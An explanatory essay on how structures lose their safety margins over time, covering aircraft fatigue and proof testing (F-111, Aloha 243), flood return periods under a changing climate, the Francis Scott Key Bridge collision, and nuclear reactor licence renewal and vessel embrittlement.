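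Fatigue is the gradual cracking of a material under repeated loads, each too small to break it. It destroyed Comet airliners in 1954. A factor of safety of 1.5 describes a structure's strength when new, and fatigue can use up that strength even if no load ever exceeds the limit.

Three laboratories repeatedly loaded whole B-47s for the Air Force. Boeing's test aircraft broke after 1,275 test hours, in a part of the fuselage nobody had identified as critical, and Douglas's broke in the same place a month later. Huston's *Results of a Cyclic Load Test of an RB-47E Airplane* describes the third test, in which engineers reinforced the fuselage early because of the cracks in the other two aircraft. The laboratories' results differed significantly even though the Air Force had specified identical loads. In June 1958 General Curtis LeMay approved the Aircraft Structural Integrity Program to control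 fatigue across the fleet and predict how long each type of aircraft would last.

### The F-111 and the limits of a long test

Under the new programme, engineers ran a fatigue test on one aircraft and divided the hours it survived by a scatter factor, usually four, because apparently identical parts can last for very different lengths of time. A fighter with a planned life of 4,000 hours had to survive 16,000 in the test. The right factor depends on the material. Lincoln gives about 3.5 as an example for aluminium, but high-strength steel may need as much as 13.

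The F-111 fighter-bomber's wings swept back in flight on pivots of high-strength steel. After several failures and modifications, a test article reached 16,000 hours. The Air Force credited the design with a life of 6,000 hours because the test loads were more severe than those it expected in service. On 22 December 1969, an F-111 with about 100 flight hours lost a wing during a pull-up over Nevada, and both crew members died. Dividing the 16,000 test hours by a scatter factor as high as 13 would still have allowed the aircraft about 1,200 hours.

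The steel had cracked during manufacture. Magnetic, ultrasonic and X-ray inspections all missed the flaw because of the part's awkward shape and the crack's tightness and orientation. The long laboratory test could not have revealed it either, since the flaw was in a different aircraft.

### How fast a crack grows

A crack concentrates stress at its tip. Engineers measure the effect with the stress intensity factor, K:

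K = Y × σ × √(π × a)

Here σ is the stress in the part, a is the size of the crack, and Y is a correction for the shape of the crack and the part. The part breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness. The critical crack size is therefore

critical size = (toughness ÷ (Y × σ))² ÷ π

Doubling the stress cuts the critical size to a quarter.

Below that size, each load makes the crack slightly longer. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Assessment Handbook*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers several rules for predicting the growth. One of the simplest is the Paris law:

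growth per cycle = C × (ΔK)^m

ΔK is the change in K between the lowest and highest stress in a cycle. Engineers find C and m by growing cracks in samples of the material.

Take an imaginary steel part with a toughness of 60 MPa√m (megapascals times the square root of a metre) and Y equal to 1. On each flight its stress rises from zero to 400 MPa and falls again. If m is 3 and C is 10⁻¹¹, with crack sizes in metres, the crack grows as follows:

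| Crack size | Growth per flight | Flights until the part breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.11 thousandths of a mm | 11,100 |
| 2 mm | 0.32 thousandths of a mm | 5,900 |
| 3.2 mm | 0.64 thousandths of a mm | 3,300 |
| 5 mm | 1.3 thousandths of a mm | 1,300 |
| 7.2 mm | 2.2 thousandths of a mm | 0 |

The crack grows about 19 times as fast at the end as it did at 1 mm. Someone who measured the growth rate early and assumed it would stay constant would expect the part to last several times longer than it does.

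### Assuming that the crack is already there

After the F-111 accident, the Air Force adopted damage tolerance. Engineers assume that a structure already contains a crack, calculate how long the crack would take to become critical, and schedule inspections to find it before then. Lincoln writes that assessing all the major aircraft in the inventory took more than a million hours of work in the 1970s and 1980s. The Air Force's recent aircraft must last two planned lifetimes with an initial crack of 1.27 mm.

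The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C(USAF)* limits the interval between repeat inspections to half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical size. If inspectors can detect 1 mm cracks in the hypothetical part, they should check it at least every 5,500 flights. A crack that reaches 1 mm just after one inspection will go through two more before it can break the part, and will be about 2.1 mm long at the first of these.

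A crack is usually called "detectable" if inspectors find it 90% of the time. If their misses were independent, two inspections would miss only about 1% of such cracks. But three different methods missed the F-111 flaw, so the actual percentage may be much higher for a part that is hard to examine.

The interval also depends on how people use the aircraft. If harder flying raised the stress by 20%, the critical crack size would fall to 5 mm, and a 1 mm crack would reach it in about 5,700 flights instead of 11,100. Inspections every 5,500 flights would usually give inspectors only one chance to find the crack. In a similar case, the Air Force's training command changed how it flew the T-38 training jet without telling the maintenance engineers, so nobody adjusted the inspection intervals.

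Structures with backup parts still need inspections. After an F-4 fighter crashed in 1973, the Air Force concluded that a second load path makes a structure safe only if inspectors find the first broken part before the backup fails.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. The pilots landed on Maui, but a flight attendant who had been standing under the missing section died.

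The fuselage panels overlapped at their edges, where glue and three rows of rivets held them together. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the designers intended the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. As the glue came apart, the load shifted to the rivets, and cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Small cracks like these are hard to find and can suddenly join into one long crack.

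Aloha also tracked the age of its aircraft in flight hours when it should have counted flights. Cabin pressure stretches the fuselage once per flight, so the number of flights matters more than the hours. Aloha carried out heavy maintenance every 15,000 flight hours, a shorter interval than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But its flights averaged 24 minutes, and it accumulated them about twice as fast as Boeing had assumed. Aloha's interval therefore included as many flights as Boeing would have expected in about 30,000 hours.

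Boeing had relied on metal straps to stop a long crack, so that the skin would flap open and release the air safely. Several tests and the fleet's record had seemed to confirm that the skin would fail this way. Because such a flap would be obvious, the inspection programme for older 737s left out the thinnest fuselage skin.

The accident is weaker evidence against inspection than it might appear, because better maintenance might well have prevented it. NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the airline's failure to detect the damage as the probable cause. A passenger noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody. At another joint, investigators found cracks that a required inspection should have detected the year before.

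### A final limit on service

The KC-135 tanker is stronger evidence that inspection eventually stops working. Its wings contained rows of highly stressed fastener holes, and if a neighbouring piece of skin broke, a crack of only 1 mm at one of these holes could reduce the wing's strength well below limit load. Lincoln describes one aircraft with 11,558 flight hours whose cracks had lined up along a joint. Boeing calculated that the joint would have failed at 70% of limit load. The Air Force had expected the wings to last 13,000 hours but replaced their lower surfaces after 8,000 to 9,000 hours, without losing an aircraft.

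A structure has widespread fatigue damage when it has so many cracks, so close together, that it no longer has the strength it needs to survive partial damage. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) explains that the cracks start too small to detect reliably and may then join and grow so quickly that the structure fails before the next inspection.

The FAA therefore required manufacturers of large airliners to set a "limit of validity" in flights, flight hours or both. They must demonstrate with tests and analysis that widespread fatigue damage will not occur up to that limit. Airlines may not fly an aircraft beyond its limit unless somebody produces evidence for a longer limit and the FAA approves it.

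An aircraft may need modifications to reach its limit of validity. The FAA's *Establishing and Implementing Limit of Validity to Prevent Widespread Fatigue Damage* (2011) starts from the age at which half the fleet would have widespread damage if nobody intervened. In its example, airlines modify or replace the structure at half that age if inspections can find the cracks, and at a third if they can't. If that age were 120,000 flights, the deadlines would be 60,000 and 40,000 flights respectively. Airlines can't wait until they measure a loss of strength, because strength hardly changes during the long period when cracks are forming and then falls as they grow.

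American Airlines and the trade group for US airlines objected that no catastrophic accident since Aloha had been directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage, and that even in Aloha it was only one factor. The FAA listed three firefighting aircraft that had lost their wings to fatigue between 1994 and 2002, but these were old military designs. Its better argument was that it had issued about 100 orders since 1988 to deal with widespread fatigue damage, and had later replaced most of them because airlines needed to inspect more of the structure or modify it.

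The rule was less strict than it sounds. Some manufacturers planned limits 33% to 180% above the original design life, and the FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft to retire in 20 years. It mainly made manufacturers produce evidence to support the extra years.

### What surviving a proof test shows

A proof test can reveal dangerous cracks that inspectors can't see. Engineers subject the actual aircraft or part to a higher load than it should meet in service. If it survives, any crack it contained was too small to break it under that load.

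Suppose engineers load the imaginary steel part to a proof stress of 600 MPa. The largest crack that could survive is

(60 ÷ 600)² ÷ π = 0.0032 m, or 3.2 mm

At the service stress of 400 MPa, the critical size is

(60 ÷ 400)² ÷ π = 0.0072 m, or 7.2 mm

The part might have no cracks, but in the worst case it has a 3.2 mm crack, which would take about 3,300 flights to grow to 7.2 mm. Engineers have to repeat the test before then, preferably with some flights to spare. AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method* calls this growth period the minimum safe interval, because any smaller crack would take longer to become critical.

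Unusually tough metal is a disadvantage in this calculation because a larger crack can survive the test. If the toughness were 70 MPa√m, a 4.3 mm crack could survive. US military guidance is therefore to use an upper bound for toughness when calculating the largest surviving crack. If engineers also kept the cautious value of 60 MPa√m for service, the safe interval would fall to about 1,900 flights.

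Cold has the opposite effect, because it makes some steels more brittle. If cooling reduced the part's toughness to 45 during the test, the part would break if it had a crack larger than 1.8 mm. A part that passed would regain its toughness of 60 at its normal temperature, and a 1.8 mm crack would then need about 6,600 flights to become critical, so the cold test would double the interval without a higher load.

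### The F-111 cold proof tests

AFGROW's *Proof Test Determinations* credits Tiffany and Masters with suggesting in 1965 that proof tests be used to find cracks. Engineers first used the method on rocket motor cases and tanks, after many failed launches at Cape Canaveral. Tiffany later served on the panel that advised the Air Force on the F-111.

The Air Force grounded the F-111 fleet after the accident in 1969. In 1970 it began a recovery programme, which included cooling each aircraft to −40 °C and loading it to its design limits of +7.33g and −2.4g. Both directions matter because a crack opens when the metal around it is stretched. Bending a wing up stretches its lower surface, and bending it down stretches its upper surface.

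By February 1972 the Air Force had tested 340 aircraft. It repeated the tests about every 1,500 flight hours according to Lincoln, or every 1,000 according to AFGROW. By the time Lincoln wrote, 11 major failures had occurred on the test stand, from defects that could have destroyed the aircraft in flight. The aircraft that failed would all have failed in service earlier than the fatigue test had suggested.

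Breaking an aircraft on the ground is expensive, but these aircraft would probably have been lost in flight otherwise. The Air Force also treated each failure as if it had been a crash, inspecting the rest of the fleet and modifying aircraft where necessary, so a failure could make the aircraft that had passed safer.

### Testing one aircraft to destruction

Manufacturers test a new airliner design differently, by bending the wings of one aircraft that will never fly. They go up to ultimate load, which is 1.5 times limit load, and sometimes continue until something breaks. The wings of the Boeing 777 broke in 1995 at 1.54 times limit load, just above the requirement. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times limit load, roughly 3% below the requirement. In 2019 the fuselage of a Boeing 777X test aircraft split at about 99% of ultimate load.

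Regulators certified the A380 later in 2006 without asking Airbus to break another wing. Airbus reinforced the weak area and used calculations, checked against the measurements from the test, to show that the strengthened wing would hold. The decision was reasonable because the calculations had been nearly right and the test had shown where they were wrong. It would have been harder to defend if the wing had broken at half the expected load, because the engineers would then have misunderstood how it carried its loads.

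A destruction test measures the strength of a design but destroys the aircraft tested. A proof test shows that a particular aircraft has at least a certain strength, but not how much more load it could bear. The F-111 needed proof tests because the danger came from flaws in individual aircraft, which testing a different aircraft could not rule out.

### What a proof test can miss or damage

A crack slightly too small to break the part may still grow during the test. The calculated interval remains valid, because the crack must have been under 3.2 mm at the peak load, but the test has used up some of the part's life. Too high a proof stress could also permanently deform the metal.

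A high load can have a more misleading effect, because in some metals it slows later crack growth. The Air Force ran two fatigue tests on the KC-135. The first applied 90% of limit load every 200 flights, and engineers found 367 cracks. The second applied only 62%, which was closer to real use, and they found 1,060. Lincoln attributes the difference to the high loads in the first test. A cautious engineer would not assume that a proof test will slow cracks in the same way, because the effect depends on the loads that follow.

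A test also has to produce the kind of damage engineers are worried about. The C-141 transport's landing gear had absorbed hydrogen during refurbishment, and hydrogen can crack steel slowly under a steady load. A brief overload might not have revealed this cracking, so engineers kept the gear under load for 500 hours. Similarly, bending a wing shows little about whether the fuselage can hold cabin pressure, or whether rust will start a new crack next year.

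A part with a row of many 1 mm cracks might easily pass its proof test, since each crack is well below 3.2 mm. But the inspection interval of 3,300 flights assumes that one crack grows alone, so it could be much too long if the cracks joined up.

### Before engineers can set the next test date

To calculate when to repeat a proof test, engineers need a growth law that holds for the actual material, loads and surroundings. Without one, the test shows only that the part was strong enough on the day. Toughness may change too. Radiation, for example, makes the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle, which reduces the critical crack size even if no crack grows. The growth law also has to use the right measure of age, as Aloha's short flights showed. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth* says that, to cover remaining uncertainties, a structure must withstand service for longer than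 the planned inspection interval.

A proof test has to load the part in the same way as the service loads that could break it, and at least as severely. This was fairly straightforward for the F-111, because engineers knew the danger was a crack in the steel around the wing pivots, and they could bend the wings to open such a crack.

Finally, somebody must be able to reach the structure again and take it out of use if it fails. One of the firefighting aircraft that lost a wing had cracked in a place that was hard to inspect. The Air Force was in a much better position with the F-111 because it could ground the whole fleet and test each aircraft before relying on it again.

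## Return periods when loads are rising

Cracks and rust reduce the load a structure can bear, but even a sound structure can lose its margin if floods, winds or ships grow beyond what its designers expected. Engineers usually choose a design flood or wind from past records, which works well only while the future resembles the past.

### From past records to a 100-year flood

Engineers typically take a river's highest water level in each year on record and fit a curve to these maxima. The curve gives the chance that the river will exceed a given height in any one year. A 100-year flood is the level that the river has a 1% chance of exceeding each year, and 100 years is its return period. Engineers treat rainfall and wind speeds the same way.

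Most records are shorter than the return periods needed for design, so engineers have to extrapolate beyond anything they have measured. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, used 75 years of rainfall data from Manjimup in Western Australia to estimate the daily winter rainfall that had a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060. The estimate was 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm, so the true figure could easily be 30% higher or lower.

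If the return period is T years and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in N years is

1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

A structure that lasts 50 years has a 39.5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of facing at least one 100-year flood. The average wait for such a flood is 100 years, but it has an even chance of coming within 69 years and almost a 10% chance of coming in the first ten.

Suppose the yearly chance of a flood rises steadily from 1% to 3% over the 50 years. The chance of avoiding a flood for the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding one in each year, which fall from 0.99 in the first year to 0.97 in the last. That product is about 0.36, so the chance of at least one flood is about 64%.

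| Yearly chance | First 25 years | Second 25 years | All 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 22% | 22% | 39.5% |
| Rises from 1% to 3% | 31% | 47% | 64% |
| Stays at 3% | 53% | 53% | 78% |

If the yearly chance of a flood stayed at 1%, the structure would take twice as long, 100 years, to reach almost the same total risk (63%).

Counting large floods would be a poor way to detect the rising risk, because there is still a 36% chance that no flood exceeds the design level in 50 years. Engineers can learn more from smaller floods, which are more common, but they have to assume that large and small floods are changing together.

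Official estimates of the 100-year storm can change substantially, as they did in Texas. For decades, most places there used estimates from a 1961 atlas. KEDT's *Latest Precipitation Models Still Seem to Underestimate Risk as ‘1,000-Year’ Rain Events* (2026) reports that the atlas's 2018 replacement, Atlas 14, raised the benchmark rainfall west of San Antonio by 30 to 40%. Even under the new figures, storms in South Texas in 2025 and July 2026 both ranked as 1,000-year events.

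Two such storms in two years are only weak evidence that the estimates are too low, because they flooded different rivers. If a state had 200 places with independent weather, it would have a 1,000-year storm somewhere about every five years. But the risk consultant Matthew Berg told KEDT that the models do appear to underestimate the risk, and that including the recent storms will raise the next estimates. He and the state climatologist, John Nielsen-Gammon, attribute earlier increases in the estimates partly to a warming climate and partly to better knowledge of the past. The cause makes little difference to a drain that is already too small, but it matters a good deal when designing the next one, because better knowledge corrects an old error once, while warming will continue to raise the risk.

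### Is stationarity dead?

Stationarity is the assumption that probabilities stay the same over time. A stationary river can still have wet and dry decades, but its underlying chance of a flood of a given size doesn't change. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, argued that climate change had made this assumption unsuitable as the default for planning water projects. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades.

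The obvious alternative is to add a trend to the model, but this has a cost. A model with a trend has more quantities to estimate from the same short record, so its estimates are less precise. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, describe the choice as a trade-off between bias, which is a consistent error in one direction, and variance, which is random scatter. The typical size of the combined error is

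√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose a model without a trend puts the design flood 0.2 metres too low on average, with a standard error of 0.3 metres, giving a typical error of 0.36 metres. A model with the correct trend has no bias, but if its standard error is 0.5 metres, its typical error is larger. If the river is changing faster and the first model's bias is 0.6 metres, that model's typical error is 0.67 metres and the trend is worth including.

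Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would include a trend only if engineers can explain it, check it against data and project it forward. For example, they accept a trend for a river whose surroundings are being built over, where engineers know how the paved area has changed. They would not include an unexplained rise in the record. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that longer records are full of local trends that later reverse.

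Serinaldi and Kilsby, in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), re-examined three published examples: the Red River of the North and creeks in Charlotte and Trenton. They concluded that a trend chosen only because it fits the data may add uncertainty without making predictions more accurate, and can produce physically inconsistent results. The trend also has to hold for the structure's whole life. Rootzén and Katz point out that a straight line and a curve may fit past data almost equally well and then diverge.

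The original group replied in *On Critiques of 'Stationarity is Dead'* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015). They agreed that a trend adds uncertainty and said they had never proposed to estimate one from past records alone. But they thought the critics worried too much about seeing a trend that isn't there and too little about missing a real one. Physics gives good reason to expect the water cycle to change, even where the change is still too small to distinguish from natural variation. They also pointed out that some critics recommended still assuming stationarity but allowing for greater uncertainty in future, which is itself a change in the probabilities.

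The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both would use a trend with a known cause and a reliable projection. They mainly disagree about rivers and rainfall, where warming is a known cause but its local effect is uncertain. Milly and colleagues have the better argument about what engineers should worry about, because a model without a trend underestimates rising loads. The combined error in the formula above doesn't reflect this danger, since it counts a wall that is too low as no worse than one that is too high. But Serinaldi and Kilsby are right that fitting a line to 50 noisy points is a bad remedy. A larger allowance for uncertainty is often more sensible, and Milly and colleagues themselves say that nobody has found a suitable successor to stationarity.

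Some engineers model floods from their physical causes instead of from the year. Condon (2015) modelled floods on the upper Truckee River from monthly precipitation and temperature, then used climate projections to calculate the chance of future floods. This gives the trend a physical basis, but any error in the climate projections carries over to the flood estimates.

Engineers don't always allow for rising loads, even when the cause is familiar. Richard Vogel, an engineer, studied flood records across the United States and found some of the largest increases in flooding around big cities. He told EARTH Magazine in *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that there was no standard way to correct the 100-year flood for urbanisation.

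### Risk over the whole design life

A return period is awkward to use when probabilities change, because the average wait for a flood depends on what happens after the structure is no longer in use. Rootzén and Katz illustrate this with a hypothetical dike planned to last 50 years. The dike's risk during those 50 years is the same whether flood levels stop rising afterwards or keep rising indefinitely, but the average wait for water to overtop it is 788 years if they stop and 251 years if they continue.

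Rootzén and Katz propose stating the risk over the years when the structure will be in use. The owner chooses those years and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5% between 2015 and 2064. Engineers estimate the distribution of the highest water level in each year, then find the height for which the yearly chances of staying below it multiply to 95%. Rootzén and Katz call this height the design life level.

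In their example, the typical yearly maximum and the spread around it both grow by 0.2% of their starting values each year. The design life level is 11.5 metres, compared with 10.9 metres if nothing changed. Under the same assumptions, a dike built to 10.9 metres would have about a 6.5% chance of flooding instead of 5%. An 11.5-metre dike would meet its target until 2064, but if it stayed in use for another 50 years, its risk over that period would be about 8%. To keep that risk at 5%, it would have to be 12.6 metres high.

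A single risk figure for the whole period does not show how the risk changes from year to year. A structure could be very safe for 40 years and quite unsafe for the last ten. Rootzén and Katz therefore also describe a limit on the risk in the worst single year. For the same dike, keeping the chance of flooding below 0.1% in every year until 2064 requires a height of 12.0 metres.

Read and Vogel (2015), in *Reliability, return periods, and risk under nonstationarity*, also recommend replacing the average return period with reliability, the chance of getting through a planning period without exceeding the design level. They prefer reliability even when probabilities are constant, because the average wait is a poor guide to when the next flood will come. This seems a clear improvement in how engineers describe risk, but it doesn't make the yearly probabilities more accurate. An owner who asks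 for a 5% risk will still get a design level that depends on the assumed trend.

### Rainfall maps, building loads and dams

Most design values are still based on the assumption of stationarity. The UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* found that British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges all relied on this assumption. Only mean sea level was routinely treated as non-stationary.

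In the United States, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the rainfall estimates that many local codes use. Its next set, Atlas 15, will account for trends in the historical record. NOAA also planned a second volume with estimates of future rainfall, calculated by multiplying the historical estimates by adjustment factors from climate models.

The status of that second volume has been unclear. The Association of State Floodplain Managers reported in *After Brief Delay, NOAA's Atlas 15 Project Moves Ahead* that the government had paused contracts for about a month and that NOAA then confirmed both volumes. But a NOAA presentation by Smith (2025) said the full release would contain only one. NOAA's project page still described two in early 2026, with the first final estimates scheduled for that year and others for 2027. In July 2026, KEDT still called the 2018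 figures the latest official data for Texas.

A 2023 supplement to ASCE 7, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for loads on buildings, raised the design flood for most buildings from the 100-year to the 500-year level. This cuts the chance that a flood will exceed the design level within 50 years from 39.5% to 9.5%. Essential buildings such as hospitals must be designed for the 1,000-year flood, which reduces the chance to 4.9%. Designers near the coast must also allow for sea-level rise over at least 50 years. The standard thus includes a projected trend for sea level, which is relatively easy to project, but still estimates other flood hazards from historical records and requires a larger margin against them.

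Dams whose failure could kill many people need a more extreme design load. American engineers have traditionally used the "probable maximum precipitation", the most rain that is physically possible at a site over a given time. They start with the largest storms on record in the region and scale up the rainfall to match the moistest air they think could occur there. If a storm dropped 400 mm and the air could have held 25% more moisture, they would count it as 500 mm. They then estimate how much rain each storm would have dropped at the site and choose a value at least as high as every estimate.

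In *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a committee of the US National Academies recommended abandoning the idea of a physical maximum and defining the design rainfall as an amount with an extremely low yearly chance of being exceeded during a specified climate period. Engineers can't show that the old method gives a true upper limit, because a larger storm may be possible even if none has occurred yet. A stated probability also lets them compare dams and revise the estimate as the climate warms.

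Under the committee's definition, a dam's owner will have to admit that rainfall could still exceed the design value, which the word "maximum" made easy to forget. Setting that value still takes judgement. Nobody has enough data to measure directly how large a storm with a yearly chance of one in a million would be, so the estimate will depend on models of the far tail of the rainfall distribution, just as estimates of very small failure probabilities for buildings depend on tail models.

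### Bigger ships and the Francis Scott Key Bridge

People decide how large ships are and which ports they visit, whereas bridge owners can't control the rain. On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six members of a road crew.

The bridge opened in 1977. Three years later a 390-foot container ship, the Blue Nagoya, struck it and caused only minor damage. The Dali was 984 feet long and, according to the NTSB, about ten times the size of the Blue Nagoya. In the design formula of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), the force of a collision is proportional to the ship's speed and to the square root of the weight it can carry. If "ten times the size" means ten times that weight, the Dali would hit with about 3.2 times the force at the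 same speed. A pier that survived a collision with the smaller ship could therefore be far too weak to survive one with the larger ship.

AASHTO published a method for calculating this risk in 1991. In simplified form, it is

yearly collapse frequency = ships per year × chance of going off course × chance of then hitting the bridge × chance that the hit causes a collapse

Engineers repeat the calculation for each type of ship and each part of the bridge that a ship could hit, then add the results. They also account for barriers that would stop or deflect a ship. For critical or essential bridges, the total should be no more than 1 in 10,000 a year.

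After the collapse, the NTSB applied the method to the Key Bridge and found that its risk had been almost 30 times the threshold, or nearly 0.3% a year. At that rate, a bridge would have about a 14% chance of collapsing in 50 years, compared with 0.5% for one at the threshold. The Key Bridge's risk was lower in its early years because ships were smaller then.

The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had not done the calculation. Federal rules required it for new bridges but not for ones designed before AASHTO published the method. In March 2025 NTSB urged 30 owners of 68 bridges in 19 states to assess the bridges' risk, and to prepare a plan to reduce it if it was above the threshold. NTSB said the owners didn't know whether their bridges met the standard, but did not claim that the bridges were likely to collapse.

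This trend was much easier to see than a change in rainfall, because ports know which ships visit them and shipping companies order new vessels years in advance. The owner only needed to repeat a standard calculation as the ships grew, and a more complicated model would have added little.

### Building a dike that can grow

When engineers are unsure how fast a load will rise, they can build for the near future and make the structure easy to strengthen. Rootzén and Katz recommend planning for later strengthening at the design stage. Their dike could start at 11.5 metres, with a foundation wide and strong enough for 12.6 metres. The owner would also keep the land next to it free of buildings, because a taller dike usually needs a wider base.

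Suppose building to the full height now would add $20 million to the cost. The adaptable design adds $5 million now for a stronger foundation and extra land, and raising the dike later would cost another $18 million. If there is an even chance that the dike will need raising, the adaptable design adds an expected 5 + 0.5 × 18, or $14 million. Building to the full height now is cheaper only if that chance is above about 83%. Waiting is often even more attractive than this comparison implies, because money spent decades from now is usually less of a burden than money spent today.

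The saving is real only if somebody eventually raises the dike. The people who promised to do so may have retired by then, and their successors may spend the money on something else or fail to act on new estimates, as Fukushima's owner did. An adaptable design therefore needs a trigger that the owner agrees to in advance and a way to pay for the work.

The trigger has to come early enough for the work to be finished before the risk exceeds the limit. If the yearly chance of flooding rises steadily from 1% to 3% over 50 years, the owner will tolerate no more than 2%, and raising the dike takes ten years, then work must begin when the chance reaches 1.6%, because it grows by 0.4 percentage points in ten years. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so the owner should preferably use an observable trigger, such as average sea level, and leave extra time in case it rises faster than expected.

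### A usable trend and enough time

Engineers can plan for a rising load if they know what is driving it and roughly how fast it will grow. They can project loads fairly well from sea level and ship size, but may learn very little from a few decades of rainfall at one site. If the rate is uncertain, they can add reserve or plan to adapt, but both require some idea of the worst plausible growth. Someone also has to keep measuring the load, because its growth may speed up.

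The owner of a structure must strengthen it before the growing load uses up the margin. Sea level usually rises slowly enough for a city to design, fund and build a higher wall. But the ships passing under a bridge can become much larger as soon as a port finishes dredging a deeper channel, and barriers around the piers may take years to build. If the barriers can't be ready in time, the owner has to limit the load, for example by keeping the largest ships out or having tugs escort them past the bridge.

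## Nuclear licence renewal and power uprates

Some regulators make their approvals expire so that owners have to show again that a plant is safe. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the NRC license a power reactor for up to 40 years. POWER's *Duke Energy’s Robinson Nuclear Plant Gets NRC Approval to Operate Until 2050* attributes this term to economic considerations, not to technological limits. Owners can then apply for renewals of up to 20 years each, and the NRC notes that neither the Act nor its own regulations limit the number of renewals.

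The 40-year licence term had little to do with engineering, but it gave engineers a convenient period over which to estimate how many neutrons would strike the reactor vessel or how often the pipes would heat up and cool down. Some safety calculations therefore expire with the licence, although the plant is in much the same condition as it was the day before.

### What a renewal examines

The NRC started preparing for licence renewals in 1982 with a workshop on ageing. According to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Regulations*, the research that followed found that many kinds of ageing were readily manageable and did not rule out longer operation. The NRC issued its renewal rule, 10 CFR Part 54, in 1991 and revised it in 1995.

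Licence renewal concentrates on long-lived parts that do their job without moving, such as the vessel, pipes and concrete, rather than reopening every question about the plant. A pump usually shows signs of wear, but the NRC explains that these passive parts generally lack signs of decline that are easy to monitor.

The owner also has to list every "time-limited aging analysis" (a calculation that assumed a fixed life). For each one, federal regulations (eCFR) let the owner show that the calculation still holds for the extra years, extend the calculation to the end of the new term, or show that the plant will manage the ageing.

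Suppose engineers designed a pipe connection for 200 start-ups and shutdowns. If the plant has had 70 by year 35, it will have about 120 by year 60 at the same rate, so the original calculation still holds. If it has had 150, it will have about 257 by year 60. The owner then has to redo the calculation for a larger number, or commit to inspecting the connection and repairing or replacing it if cracks appear.

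The NRC can renew a plant's licence if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep meeting its existing requirements. The purpose of managing ageing is to find and fix deterioration before it affects safety. Renewal does not guarantee that every part will last, and the plant may still have to close early.

### The vessel becomes more brittle

The reactor vessel most clearly limits a plant's life because replacing it is not practical. Neutrons from the core knock atoms in its steel out of place and help copper and other elements form tiny clusters, which make the steel more brittle. The steel is tough when hot and brittle when cold, and neutrons raise the temperature at which it changes from one to the other. Engineers track this rise with a number called the reference temperature.

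The main danger in a pressurised-water reactor is thermal shock. If the reactor loses coolant, emergency pumps send cold water into the hot vessel to protect the fuel. The inner surface cools, but the hot metal behind it limits how much it can shrink, which puts the surface under tension. If the pressure is also high, an existing crack could run through the wall.

The federal regulation 10 CFR 50.61 sets the screening limit on the reference temperature at 270 °F for plates, forgings and lengthwise welds, and at 300 °F for welds that run around the vessel. The second limit is higher because internal pressure puts only about half as much stress across those welds as across lengthwise ones.

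Engineers predict the reference temperature by adding three numbers:

reference temperature = starting temperature + shift + margin

shift = C × f^(0.28 − 0.1 log₁₀ f)

C depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. The exposure, f, is the number of fast neutrons that have hit each square centimetre, in units of 10¹⁹. The margin is twice the standard deviation of the prediction error, or 56 °F for a weld with a measured starting temperature.

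Take an imaginary weld that runs along the vessel. Its starting temperature is 0 °F, C is 175 °F, and it receives 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre every 40 years:

| Years of operation | f | Shift | Reference temperature, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 175 °F | 231 °F |
| 60 | 1.5 | 195 °F | 251 °F |
| 80 | 2.0 | 208 °F | 264 °F |
| 100 | 2.5 | 218 °F | 274 °F |

The weld qualifies for both 20-year renewals and reaches its limit of 270 °F after about 91 years. Under this formula, embrittlement slows over time, unlike a fatigue crack, which grows faster as it gets longer. Because it slows, a small error in the predicted reference temperature shifts the date a lot. If the true temperature were 10 °F higher than predicted, the weld would reach the limit after about 73 years, 18 years early.

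An owner who expects a plant to exceed the limit can put older fuel at the edge of the core, so that fewer neutrons reach the vessel wall, or submit a more detailed safety analysis. Since 2010 the NRC has offered an alternative rule with looser limits for owners who inspect the vessel and show that its flaws are small and few enough. Heating the vessel for several days can also restore much of its toughness. Russian engineers have done this, but no US power company has tried it on a commercial reactor.

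### Samples that age faster than the wall

Owners can check the formula against samples of steel and weld metal similar to the vessel's, which builders place in capsules inside the vessel before the reactor starts up. The capsules sit closer to the core than the vessel wall, so neutrons hit them at a higher rate. The ratio of the two rates is the lead factor, typically between 1 and 3. With a lead factor of 2.5, a capsule removed in year 32 has received as many neutrons as the wall will by year 80.

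Technicians then take small notched bars from the capsule, break them with a swinging hammer at different temperatures, and measure how far the temperature at which the steel changes from tough to brittle has shifted. Few other structures give engineers such a direct look at their future condition. The method is imperfect because the same number of neutrons may do slightly different damage when they arrive faster. Each vessel also has only a handful of capsules, which builders supplied with a 40-year plant life in mind.

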